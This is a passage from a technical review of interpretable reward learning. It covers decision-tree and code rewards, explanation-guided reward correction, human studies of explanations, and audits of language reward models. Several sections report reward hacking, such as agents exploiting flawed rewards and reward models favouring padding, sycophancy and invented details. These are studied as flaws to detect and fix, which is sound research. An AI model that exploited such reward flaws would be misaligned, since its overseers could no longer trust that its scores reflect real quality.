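Here gᵢ is the score of trajectory i, Tᵢ is its length, and n_iℓ is the number of steps it spends in leaf ℓ. Suppose one trajectory scores 20 over ten steps and spends six of them in the leaf, while another scores 5 over ten steps and spends two there. The leaf's reward is (6 × 2 + 2 × 0.5)/8 = 1.625. The program adds whichever question most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, then removes questions that don't help enough.

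A reader can see exactly what such a tree rewards, but the averaging rule affects which of several equivalent reward functions the tree represents. If the robot's trip over the bridge scores 10 and no other trip visits the same two leaves, each leaf gets 5, so reaching the bridge would seem valuable even if the people making the comparisons cared only about the delivery.

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons generated from a known reward. They measured how much performance an agent lost compared with training on the known reward, where a 100% loss means the agent did no better than random. The median loss with trees was 12%, 4% and 5% on the three tasks, while the loss with networks was no more than about 3% on any task.

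In return, the researchers could inspect the trees. One task was to chase another aircraft without dropping below an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and included this limit. It did not capture the ideal following distance of 20, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, and it used some features irrelevant to the known reward. The researchers could also trace a leaf's reward back to the data. The leaf for flying too low got its low reward from four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons between these and trajectories in the neighbouring leaf, the preferred trajectory had stayed higher.

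Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, train the whole tree at once, like a neural network. Each question in the tree sends an input left or right with some probability. Their clearest result comes from CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The true reward requires the pole to be nearly upright and the cart to stay on the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position.

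The resulting tree depended mostly on the pole's angle and had no clear limit on the cart's position. Agents trained on it got a perfect 200 from the usual starting position but averaged 7.7 when the cart started at the edge of the track, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural network's reward also did poorly from the edge, averaging 20.7. The researchers could see the tree's problem before training an agent on it, but they had to train an agent to discover the neural network's.

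They also found a flaw in the tree for Beam Rider, a shooting game. The tree gave no reward for the yellow flash that marks a destroyed ship, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to the side of the screen and never fired.

These trees are easiest to read when each input follows a single path to one leaf. For the Atari games, the best scores came from averaging over all the leaves, which makes the reward much harder to trace. Even with averaging, the trees did worse than a neural network in typical runs. Deeper trees were also harder to understand. One could instead fit a small tree to an existing network, but Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified copy may leave out the flaw that somebody needs to find.

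Researchers continue to build readable structure into learned preferences. *DT-PBO* (2025) learns trees directly from comparisons, but uses them to find the option a person likes best, not to train agents. For language models, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) bases scores on named concepts such as helpfulness, and *reward-lens* (2026) provides tools for examining existing reward models.

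### Rewards learned as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward as a Python program. Unlike the model that wrote code for Atari games, this one gets no description of the task and must infer the reward from demonstrations. It first writes several candidate programs. A fitness score measures how well each program gives high rewards to an expert's states and low rewards to other states. The language model then sees the states that a program handles badly and revises the code, and the best versions go on to the next round. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new examples of what not to reward.

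In BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with instructions such as opening a door of a certain colour, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for the code to separate expert states from the others perfectly. Agents trained on the code usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. When one program covered many tasks, they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for an older method that learns a neural network from 2,000 demonstrations per task. But on a new task involving matching doors, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward.

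Perfect separation can be weak evidence that a program recognises the goal, because it depends on which other states the program has to reject. In a test with Android phones, the demonstrations used the Clock app and the negative examples came from other apps. A program that only checked whether the Clock app was open could reject all of these without recognising whether anyone had set a timer. The language model can reduce this risk by also marking unfinished steps in the demonstrations as negative.

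The code exactly describes the learned reward, but it may mix the goal with hints for reaching it. In a task where the agent had to open two doors, the first program identified success correctly, yet agents got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then told the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path, and agents learned much faster. A reader of the new code has to work out which lines describe the goal and which only guide the agent.

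The hints may also be harmful. The program that Sapora and colleagues describe reads only the current state, so it can't use potential-based shaping, which needs the states before and after a move. Like the hypothetical chicken in Freeway, an agent could in principle earn more by waiting near the second door than by opening it.

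## Showing a learned reward to people and correcting it

An engineer can correct a reward program by rewriting the faulty line, but anyone who objects to what a neural network rewards has to turn the objection into training data. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) propose a method for this, REVEALE, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. It shows a person an explanation of the learned reward, asks whether the explanation is right, and uses the answer to correct the reward.

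### Dogs without owners

The main example is a self-driving car that learns a reward function from ranked recordings of driving. In the recordings, the driver always stops for a person crossing the road with dogs, but no dog appears alone. At least four reward functions fit this data. R1 rewards stopping for pedestrians and ignores dogs. R2 rewards stopping only for pedestrians with dogs. R3 rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs, and R4 rewards stopping for any object, including leaves and plastic bags. The driver intended R3, but the car might learn R2 and fail to stop for a dog that has run away from its owner.

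In a simplified version, each reward function is a list of four weights, where 1 means that the car earns a reward for stopping:

| | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Both together | Harmless object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 (intended) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The recordings cover only the third column, where all four agree. A thousand more recordings from the same streets would not help.

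### From explanation to correction

REVEALE starts with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives every candidate reward function a probability instead of picking one. If D is the set of ranked recordings, then

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

P(R) is the probability of a reward function before the program uses the data. P(D | R), calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, measures how well that function predicts the rankings. The four functions in the table predict the data equally well, so if they start out equally probable, each ends up with a probability of 25%.

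The agent then takes the most probable reward function, and a human tester asks it to explain the reward at a recorded state. The agent answers with the reward at that state and a feature attribution, which lists how much each feature contributed. The team's follow-up paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), gives sample numbers for a car that has learned R2 and meets a person with dogs. The reward is −0.1, and the attributions are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for their combination and 0.1 for other objects.

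The low number for dogs is a warning that the car may not stop for a dog alone. The tester got this warning by asking about a familiar scene, without having to think of stray dogs first, because an attribution can include features that are missing from the scene. In the simplified version, R2's explanation for a scene with a person and a dog is its whole row of weights, including the 0 for a dog alone.

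If the tester rejects the explanation, there are two ways to continue. The tester can supply the correct attributions, which Mahmud and colleagues consider hard to do except in simple cases. Or the agent can draw another candidate from its probabilities and explain that one too, and the tester picks the better explanation. The agent adds the answers, C, to its data:

$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

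When the reward is a weighted sum, P(C | R) is 0 for any reward function that conflicts with an answer and the same positive number for every other function. A function conflicts with a ranking if its explanation is at least as close to the rejected explanation as to the preferred one. One measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes.

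Suppose the tester prefers R3's explanation to R2's. The agent keeps R1, which is more similar to R3 (0.82) than to R2 (0.71), and R4, for which the similarities are 0.87 and 0.50. It eliminates only R2, and the other three now have a probability of one third each. If the tester then prefers R3 to R1 and R3 to R4, only R3 is left. The tester's three answers have identified the reward without any recording of a lone dog. In general, the agent repeats the process until its most probable reward function passes every test.

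For neural networks, a penalty replaces the strict rule, because searching through all possible networks would take too long. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual penalty for mispredicting the recordings. The added penalty grows as the network's attributions move away from the preferred explanation and towards the rejected one.

### How much an answer is worth

For weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues calculate how many rankings a tester has to give. To remove x% of the ambiguity in expectation, it is enough to rank

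$$k = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

random pairs of explanations. Ambiguity here means the volume of the space of weights that remain possible. Each ranking cuts that space with a flat boundary and keeps one side, which on average halves it. Removing 90% takes log₂ 10 = 3.3, or four rankings in practice, and removing 99% takes log₂ 100 = 6.6, or seven.

The figure of seven answers makes the task look easier than it is, because it is based on the region's volume. With ten weights, a region can shrink to 1% of its volume and still be 63% as wide as before in every direction, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. The proof also assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which Mahmud and colleagues admit may not hold in practice. In their experiments, accuracy peaked at 64 rankings for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

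The kind of explanation also matters. The method can use the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each feature would raise or lower the reward, or a saliency map, which Mahmud and colleagues define as the absolute value of the gradient. If the true weights are 3 and −2, the map shows 3 and 2, which would also fit weights of 3 and 2, −3 and 2, or −3 and −2. With d weights, even a perfect map leaves up to 2ᵈ candidates, or about a million for twenty weights. The recordings can determine some of the signs, but not the sign of the weight on a feature that never varies by itself.

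### Results in five simulated worlds

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated worlds, each with a gap or a misleading coincidence in the training data. The table shows the resulting agents' average reward in new situations over 60 random seeds, each with a different dataset. The baseline learned only from ranked recordings, while the other agents also received rankings of explanations.

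| World | What the training data leave unclear | Baseline | Gradients | Saliency maps | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaterWorld | Whether to avoid water or certain locations | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Whether to stop for a dog alone | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Whether lava is dangerous | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Whether good phone reception or few accidents make a good road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
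| CoinRush | Whether to recognise coins and enemies by colour | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

The last two worlds used neural networks, and the other three used weighted sums. Feedback on gradients beat the baseline in all five worlds and came very close to the best possible result in four.

A faithful explanation can still make a learned reward worse if it leaves out information the learner needs. The most instructive example is DogWalk, where saliency maps correctly showed that dogs mattered, but the agents did far worse than agents with no explanations. Their worst-case reward was −23.0, compared with −6.8 for the baseline. The likely reason is that the feedback pushed the agent to give dogs a large weight without settling whether it should be positive or negative. *REVEALE* (2023), an earlier workshop version of the work, has different numbers but the same pattern, with −6.10 for the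 baseline, −2.60 for gradients and −13.50 for saliency maps.

Mahmud and colleagues tested whether more ranked recordings would have worked as well by increasing their number from 2 to 2,048. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 recordings for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks. However, the extra recordings had the same gaps as the first ones. A single comparison between stopping and not stopping for a stray dog would distinguish R2 from R3. The experiments did not include such targeted questions, which require someone to think of the relevant situation beforehand.

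### The tester already knows the answer

If the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s), its gradient with respect to the features is w in every state. A tester who supplies the "correct explanation" therefore supplies the complete list of correct weights. Mahmud and colleagues prove that one such explanation removes all ambiguity, because the tester has written down the reward function and the agent has copied it. Abbeel and Ng turned to inverse reinforcement learning because few drivers could write down such weights. Ranking two lists is easier than writing one, but the tester still has to recognise which list is closer to the right one.

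The experiments report no human participants. The feedback came from an "oracle" that had the right answers, and the theory assumes that every answer is correct. This matters because, with weighted sums, a single mistake can give the true reward function a probability of 0, and no later answer can raise it. If a tester has a 95% chance of getting each ranking right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 64 right is 0.95⁶⁴, or less than 4%. The softer rule for neural networks should tolerate mistakes better, since a wrong answer only pulls the network in the wrong direction.

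So the experiments are good evidence that correct feedback on explanations can repair a reward, including in situations that the training data never covered, but they don't show that people can give such feedback. A tester who sees an attribution of 0.15 for dogs has to decide whether it is too low, and most drivers have never thought about what number they would choose. The 2024 paper leaves explanations in ordinary language and guarantees for testers of different accuracy to future work.

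### What people understand

Sanneman and Shah argue that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they understand where its version of the reward is wrong. Their 2021 paper proposed an experiment to compare six types of explanation, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the results of such a comparison, with reward functions of different complexity.

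Reward functions with more features were harder to understand and required more mental effort. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstraction, which groups related features together, led to better understanding than the other indirect methods and, for complex rewards, to less effort and better ratings from participants.

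When the reward is a weighted sum, REVEALE's gradient explanation lists every weight. This is direct information, so the study gives some reason to expect that people could understand it. The effort of reading it is a bigger worry, because a tester who ranks 64 pairs has to read up to 128 lists of weights, and each list gets longer with every added feature.

In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots shared the work. Across these experiments, complete information again came with a higher workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the user. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots, perhaps because each robot then had a simpler plan.

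The thesis also tested four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's. In a statistical analysis, people's scores separated into two components, one for agreement about features and weights and one for agreement about behaviour. This supports the distinction between knowing a reward rule and being able to use it, and suggests that a study measuring only one of them could be misleading.

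### Detail against effort

A designer who wants to simplify an explanation needs to know how much each simplification reduces understanding. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) measures this with two quantities from information theory. The complexity of an explanation is the number of bits of information it keeps about the original features. Its distortion is the average squared error of the best reward predictions a person could make from it.

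Suppose four squares on a map have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. A simplified map can merge squares and show only the average of each group.

| Map | Complexity | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four squares separate | 2 bits | 0 |
| {1, 0.8} and {−0.8, −1} | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| {1, −1} and {0.8, −0.8} | 1 bit | 0.82 |
| All four merged | 0 bits | 0.82 |

The second map is half as complex as the first and almost as accurate. The third is as complex as the second but no more useful than a blank map, because each of its groups averages 0. The information bottleneck method automatically searches for groupings like the second, which keep as much information as possible about the reward for a given complexity.

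In the first experiment, 51 people each saw coloured maps of two 5 × 5 grids and had to find the most rewarding path across each grid. In one grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other the rewards were random. The maps had between one and eight regions. Some grouped squares by column or row instead of by reward, which let the researchers vary distortion separately from complexity.

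Participants also ranked squares by reward. Their score was the number of pairwise rankings their order shared with the true order, divided by the number of distinct pairwise rankings in the two orders combined. If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers B, A, C, the orders share two of four distinct pairwise rankings, for a score of 0.5. The path score ran from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, so a path that earned 3, when the best earned 4 and the worst −6, would score 0.9.

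More distortion led to lower scores on both measures. For paths, the correlation was −0.68 in the random grid and −0.63 in the regular one. A model fitted to both grids predicts a path score of 1.02 with no distortion, 0.80 with a distortion of 0.1 and 0.58 with 0.2. More complex maps required more effort, which the researchers measured with NASA's standard workload questionnaire. The fitted workload rises from 80 for a map with no information to 147 for a map with 2 bits. This effect was clear in the random grid but not significant in the regular grid alone (p = 0.13).

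The correlations for the ranking score were even stronger, at −0.83 and −0.97, but the path score is better evidence of what people could do with the maps. Human answers rarely produce a correlation as strong as −0.97, and people can't rank two squares that a map has merged, so the map itself probably determined much of the ranking score. Even with no distortion, the fitted ranking score was only 0.35 out of a possible 1.

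A second experiment, with 47 people, used rewards that depended on colours. Distortion again lowered the ranking scores and complexity again raised the workload, but distortion had no significant effect on the paths that people chose (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues give two possible reasons: some participants found the best path by guessing, and people had to transfer what they learned from a separate colour chart to the grid where they did the task. Even for an uninformative chart, the fitted workload started at 156, which is higher than for the grid task with 2 bits of detail. The placement of an explanation may therefore matter as much as its level of detail.

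A simplified map can hide errors in rare cases from people trying to correct a reward. Distortion is an average, so misrepresenting a rare case barely changes it. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for stopping for a lone dog and 0 in 999 other equally likely cases. Merging all 1,000 cases adds only about 0.001 to the distortion but removes the dog from the explanation. Learned rewards tend to be wrong in rare cases because the training data contain few or no examples of them. A designer could give rare but dangerous cases more weight, but would first have to identify them.

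### A driving test for robots

A person could also question the robot instead of relying on an explanation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a robot aligned if its policy is one of the best under the human's reward function, and they look for the fewest questions needed to establish this.

In one example, a robot crosses an island. The human's reward function gives 50 for reaching the green goal, −1 for every white square and −50 for every blue water square. Two questions are enough to check the robot's preferences. The first tests whether it prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white squares, and the second tests whether it prefers white squares to water.

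To find such questions, a program first works out which actions are best under the human's reward function. It then compares each best action with each worse one. If Φ(a) is the expected discounted total of every feature after taking action a, the robot's weights w′ have to satisfy

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(\text{best action}) - \Phi(\text{worse action})\big) > 0$$

for every comparison. Many of these conditions follow from others, and the program drops them. Any robot whose weights satisfy the remaining conditions passes, and the tester doesn't have to calculate its policy.

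A robot with a reward of −500 for water would also pass, since it would take the same route. In REVEALE, a tester who compared the two lists of weights might reject it, because their cosine similarity is only 0.77. The driving test ignores differences between equivalent rewards, which is an advantage if the tester only needs to know whether the robot will behave well. But the test doesn't correct a robot that fails, as Mahmud and colleagues point out.

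The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the robot always chooses the best action under its own reward function and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. If the tester can only watch what the robot does in particular states, exact verification is impossible because the robot might act differently the next time it visits one of them.

The test can also pass a car with R2 if lone dogs never appear in the environment it was built for, because none of its conditions then involve the weight for a lone dog. Brown and colleagues partly address this problem. They prove that a tester who can build any test environment and read the robot's complete policy there needs only two environments to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. No real tester can do this with a car, although a simulator might come close for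 a small problem.

Their experiments also give a rare comparison between simulated and real people. In a driving simulator, a program asked for preferences between pairs of trajectories, then built a test from the answers. The best tests built from a simulated person's answers classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions collected. A pilot study using real people's answers reached 72% accuracy. This gap is a good reason to doubt that REVEALE would do as well with human testers as it did with perfect feedback.

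A newer approach requires even less of people, who can use it without understanding the reward at all. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* scores a reward function by how well its ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. People choose between reward functions more successfully with this score than without it. But the score can only compare trajectories that somebody has ranked. On the car's recordings, R1, R2, R3 and R4 would all get the same score, while a list of their weights would show that only R3 and R4 would make the car stop for a lone dog.

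## Finding out what a language reward model pays for

A language reward model can have billions of unnamed weights, and it returns one score for a whole response. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks why cattle can fly. A response that explains that they can't and offers further help scores 7.06. Another, which first classifies cattle as mammals but later suggests that they have wings, scores 0.30. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means a 99.9% probability that the first response is preferred, but it doesn't show whether the model rewarded accuracy, directness or the offer of help.

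One way to find out what a reward model rewards is to edit a response and score it again. When He and colleagues inserted, at the start of the worse response, a sentence stating that cattle cannot fly, the response's score rose to 3.03, closing about 40% of the gap with the better response.

### Rewriting responses

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) make such edits using a fixed list of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the higher-scoring response to be worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one to be better. The researchers then check whether the rewrite reverses the reward model's preference. The share of comparisons reversed by rewrites for an attribute measures how much the model depends on it.

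In one comparison, two reward models both favoured a response that declined to identify the owner of a phone number. The first model's preference reversed only when GPT-4o changed how sensitive or informative the response was. The second model's preference also reversed when GPT-4o made the refusal less assertive or less appropriate, so it seems to have scored the response's manner more than its respect for privacy. Only the first model had trained on data about harmlessness, so a working method should show this difference. The method also found a flaw in the first model, which gave a good answer about betting on dog fights a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

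Reversals are not always available. In two datasets of short responses, Jiang and colleagues found at least one reversal for each response in 69% and 80% of comparisons, but in a dataset of long responses they did so in only 33%.

A more basic problem is that a language model rarely changes only what it was told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that begin with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review begins with a vowel. GPT-4o fixed the typos too. Their solution is to have it rewrite the rewrite, changing the opening back:

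| Version | Begins with | Typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. RATE averages the difference between the two rewrites over many responses. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites got steadily worse, while RATE's stayed near zero.

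The correction works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and the effects of those changes on the score are additive. The first condition could easily fail for length. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens a response and drops facts when it shortens one, RATE's estimate of the effect of length will include the effect of the facts.

Reber and colleagues also found that comparing long responses with short ones, without rewriting them, gave much larger estimates of length's effect than RATE did. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That is probably too strong, because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found problems with length, as well as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and overconfidence, in five high-quality reward models.

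### Training a model to explain the scores

Both methods require someone to name an attribute before testing it. RewardExplainer, a language model, reads a prompt and two scored responses and proposes its own explanations, which He and colleagues call mechanisms. A mechanism describes one behaviour that an editor could add or remove, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

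He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate mechanisms written by GPT-4o for 4,825 pairs of responses. They then had it propose several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs and tested each proposal in two ways. In the add test, another language model writes the behaviour into the lower-scoring response, and the score should rise. In the remove test, that model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the score should fall.

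Mechanisms that passed both tests became examples of good explanations, and an equal number of the others became examples of bad ones. The explainer then trained on these with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the good example in each pair and less likely to produce the bad one. The target reward model stayed fixed.

For the final evaluation, the explainer proposed three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs. The results below are for FsfairX, an open reward model, with the smallest of three explainers.

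| Source of the mechanisms | Passed add | Passed remove | Passed both | Predicted the higher-scoring response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer after feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Without the test feedback, the explainer did no better than GPT-4o, so the feedback clearly helped. Even so, more than half of the final mechanisms failed at least one test. The last column shows that a language model using only the mechanism correctly picked the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. A mechanism can therefore correctly describe how the higher-scoring response differs from the other without identifying what raised its score.

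The advantage was smaller on two other reward models. For RM-Mistral, 43% to 45% of mechanisms passed both tests, depending on the explainer, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. For a small model from Skywork, 38% to 41% passed both, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

The comparison is unfair to contrastive explanations. Jiang and colleagues test every attribute on a pair before drawing a conclusion, but here GPT-4o picked three attributes from their list, and the 21.1% is the success rate of those guesses.

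The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of mechanisms would pass both tests. In one example from He and colleagues, the prompt asks why waves are always on land, and the mechanism is the response's invitation to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation lowered the score by 0.31, which counts as a pass, but the two responses' scores were 8.78 points apart.

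The add test in the same example has the problem that RATE tries to correct. The original response ended with an odd question about water waves on the moon. The editor replaced it with a question about which type of wave the user meant, and the score rose by 2.47. Some of that rise may have come from removing the moon question. He and colleagues compare each edit with the original, so such errors don't cancel out. They did have two language models rate the quality of the edits for 50 pairs, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10.

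### Using the explanations to repair a reward model

He and colleagues next used the mechanisms to look for biases. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept the mechanisms that passed both tests when the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral, GPT-5.5 condensed these into six biases, including biases toward padding, polished language, repetition of the user's details and precise-looking uncertainty ranges.

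To correct a reward model's bias, GPT-4o rewrote responses that people had rejected, adding the feature that the model wrongly favored. For example, it might pad a bad answer without improving it. The reward model was then trained to keep scoring the better answer higher. FsfairX was trained on 811 of these pairs mixed with 811 ordinary preference pairs, and a control version was trained on 1,622 ordinary pairs. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

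| Reward model | Before | With ordinary data | With targeted data | Targeted minus ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 3.1 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 2.5 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

In the control, ordinary data improved FsfairX by 4.6 points without any explanations, so only the other 3.1 points of the 7.6-point gain can be due to the targeting. For Skywork, the gain beyond the control was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, especially since each score seems to come from a single training run.

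The evidence from a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, is stronger for the first two models, with margins over ordinary data of 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral. Skywork's margin was again small, at 0.3. General ability to judge responses changed little, though RM-Mistral's score on a third benchmark fell from 63.5 to 62.2.

The control does not show that anyone needed RewardExplainer to find the biases. Researchers already knew that reward models can favour padding and a confident tone. A further control could use the same procedure with biases that an engineer lists from memory. If it did equally well, the improvement would be due to the targeted data rather than the explainer.

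### Searching for biases without a list

RewardExplainer can only describe differences between the two responses it is given. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a broader search, in which a language model reads many responses to prompts on one topic, along with their scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models then rewrite responses with and without each attribute.

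An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually chooses the version without it. The program keeps the most promising candidates, requests variations on them and repeats.

Their strangest discovery came from a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time, Skywork-V2-8B. On questions about politics, it gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search got there from a single response that happened to contain a typo:

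| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Minor typos | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about plausible events that never happened. Adding subtle, false details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred these versions only 16% of the time. Training a language model on such a reward encourages it to make things up.

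Some preferences depended on the topic. Formatting a response as a list raised the reward by 2.30 for how-to questions but had almost no effect across a broad mix of prompts. An audit that averages over all prompts would miss this.

The search found 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. At least one of the ten, suggesting a mental health professional to users distressed by a conspiracy theory, is not obviously a fault, since many people would consider it good advice. The method finds disagreements between the reward model and the judge, so it can flag behavior that isn't a fault, and it misses any flaw the two share.

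Wang and colleagues planted biases to test whether their method missed any. The first step was most likely to detect a planted bias when only some of the sampled responses had the attribute. It can't propose an attribute that none of the responses contain, though later variations might reach it, as they did with triple spaces. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) also avoids a preset list, using the reward model itself to guide the search for its failures.

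*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes ARGO, a method for summarising a reward model's overall preferences. ARGO trains a language model to write a rubric, or list of criteria, that lets a second model reproduce the reward model's choices. For a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences, it reached about 76% agreement on new pairs. The rubric gave credit for concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and for accepting the user's premise. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to an attractive page with broken buttons.

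Editing a response and measuring how its score changes gives stronger evidence of what a reward model rewards than checking how often a rubric agrees with the model. If confident responses in the data also tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards confidence and one that rewards length could agree with the reward model equally often. Sodhi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether removing a criterion from a rubric and training with the revised rubric would remove the unwanted behaviour.

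### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A search by a language model covers only the answers that the model proposes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit for very short answers by testing all of them. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. A token is a word or a piece of text, and each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

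Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other put "freedom" above "love" and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code. It also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that reward models learn to reject.

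The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. Some words scored well on both questions, although a simple scale from good to bad would have reversed the ranking. One was "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones on both questions, even after they accounted for how positive each word was, but this did not hold in every model.

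The effect of word frequency may come from the language model that a reward model is built from. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inheritance in ten leading reward models. If they are right, some of what a reward model rewards does not come from preference data, and cleaning up that data may not remove it.

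Scoring every token as a one-token response covers the whole vocabulary, but the same method is impractical for responses of ordinary length, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives about 16 billion two-token responses. A model that gives a low score to a single word also may not give one to a thoughtful paragraph containing it, so a finding like the one about "homosexuals" still needs to be tested with full responses.

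### Looking inside the network

The methods so far need only a reward model's scores. With access to its internals, researchers can trace how it computes them. The last step is usually simple. The network has by then turned the prompt and response into a long list of numbers h, and the score is a weighted sum of that list:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Each layer of the network adds to h, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. This resembles reward decomposition, except that nobody has named the parts. *reward-lens* provides software for this calculation and tests it on two reward models, using about 695 pairs of responses for each.

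The contributions were poor predictors of each component's causal effect on the score. That effect is measured as the change in score when the component's activity on one response is replaced with its activity on the other. Across components, the rank correlation between contribution and measured effect averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would mean that both rank the components in the same order.

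An exact breakdown can mislead because it counts only what each component adds directly to the final list. Suppose an early component detects an insult and a later one turns that signal into a penalty. The breakdown attributes the whole penalty to the later component, even though disabling the early one would also remove it.

Components are also hard to describe in words. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by learning a large dictionary of features and describing the network's activity with only a few of them at a time. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the score is approximately

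$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

A feature for apologies with a strength of 2 and w · dᵢ = −0.5 would lower the score by 1 point. The number w · dᵢ is the same for every response, so a researcher can rank all the features by how much they add to the score per unit of strength before running the model on any text. However, somebody has to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it, and the formula is no better evidence of cause than the breakdown by component.

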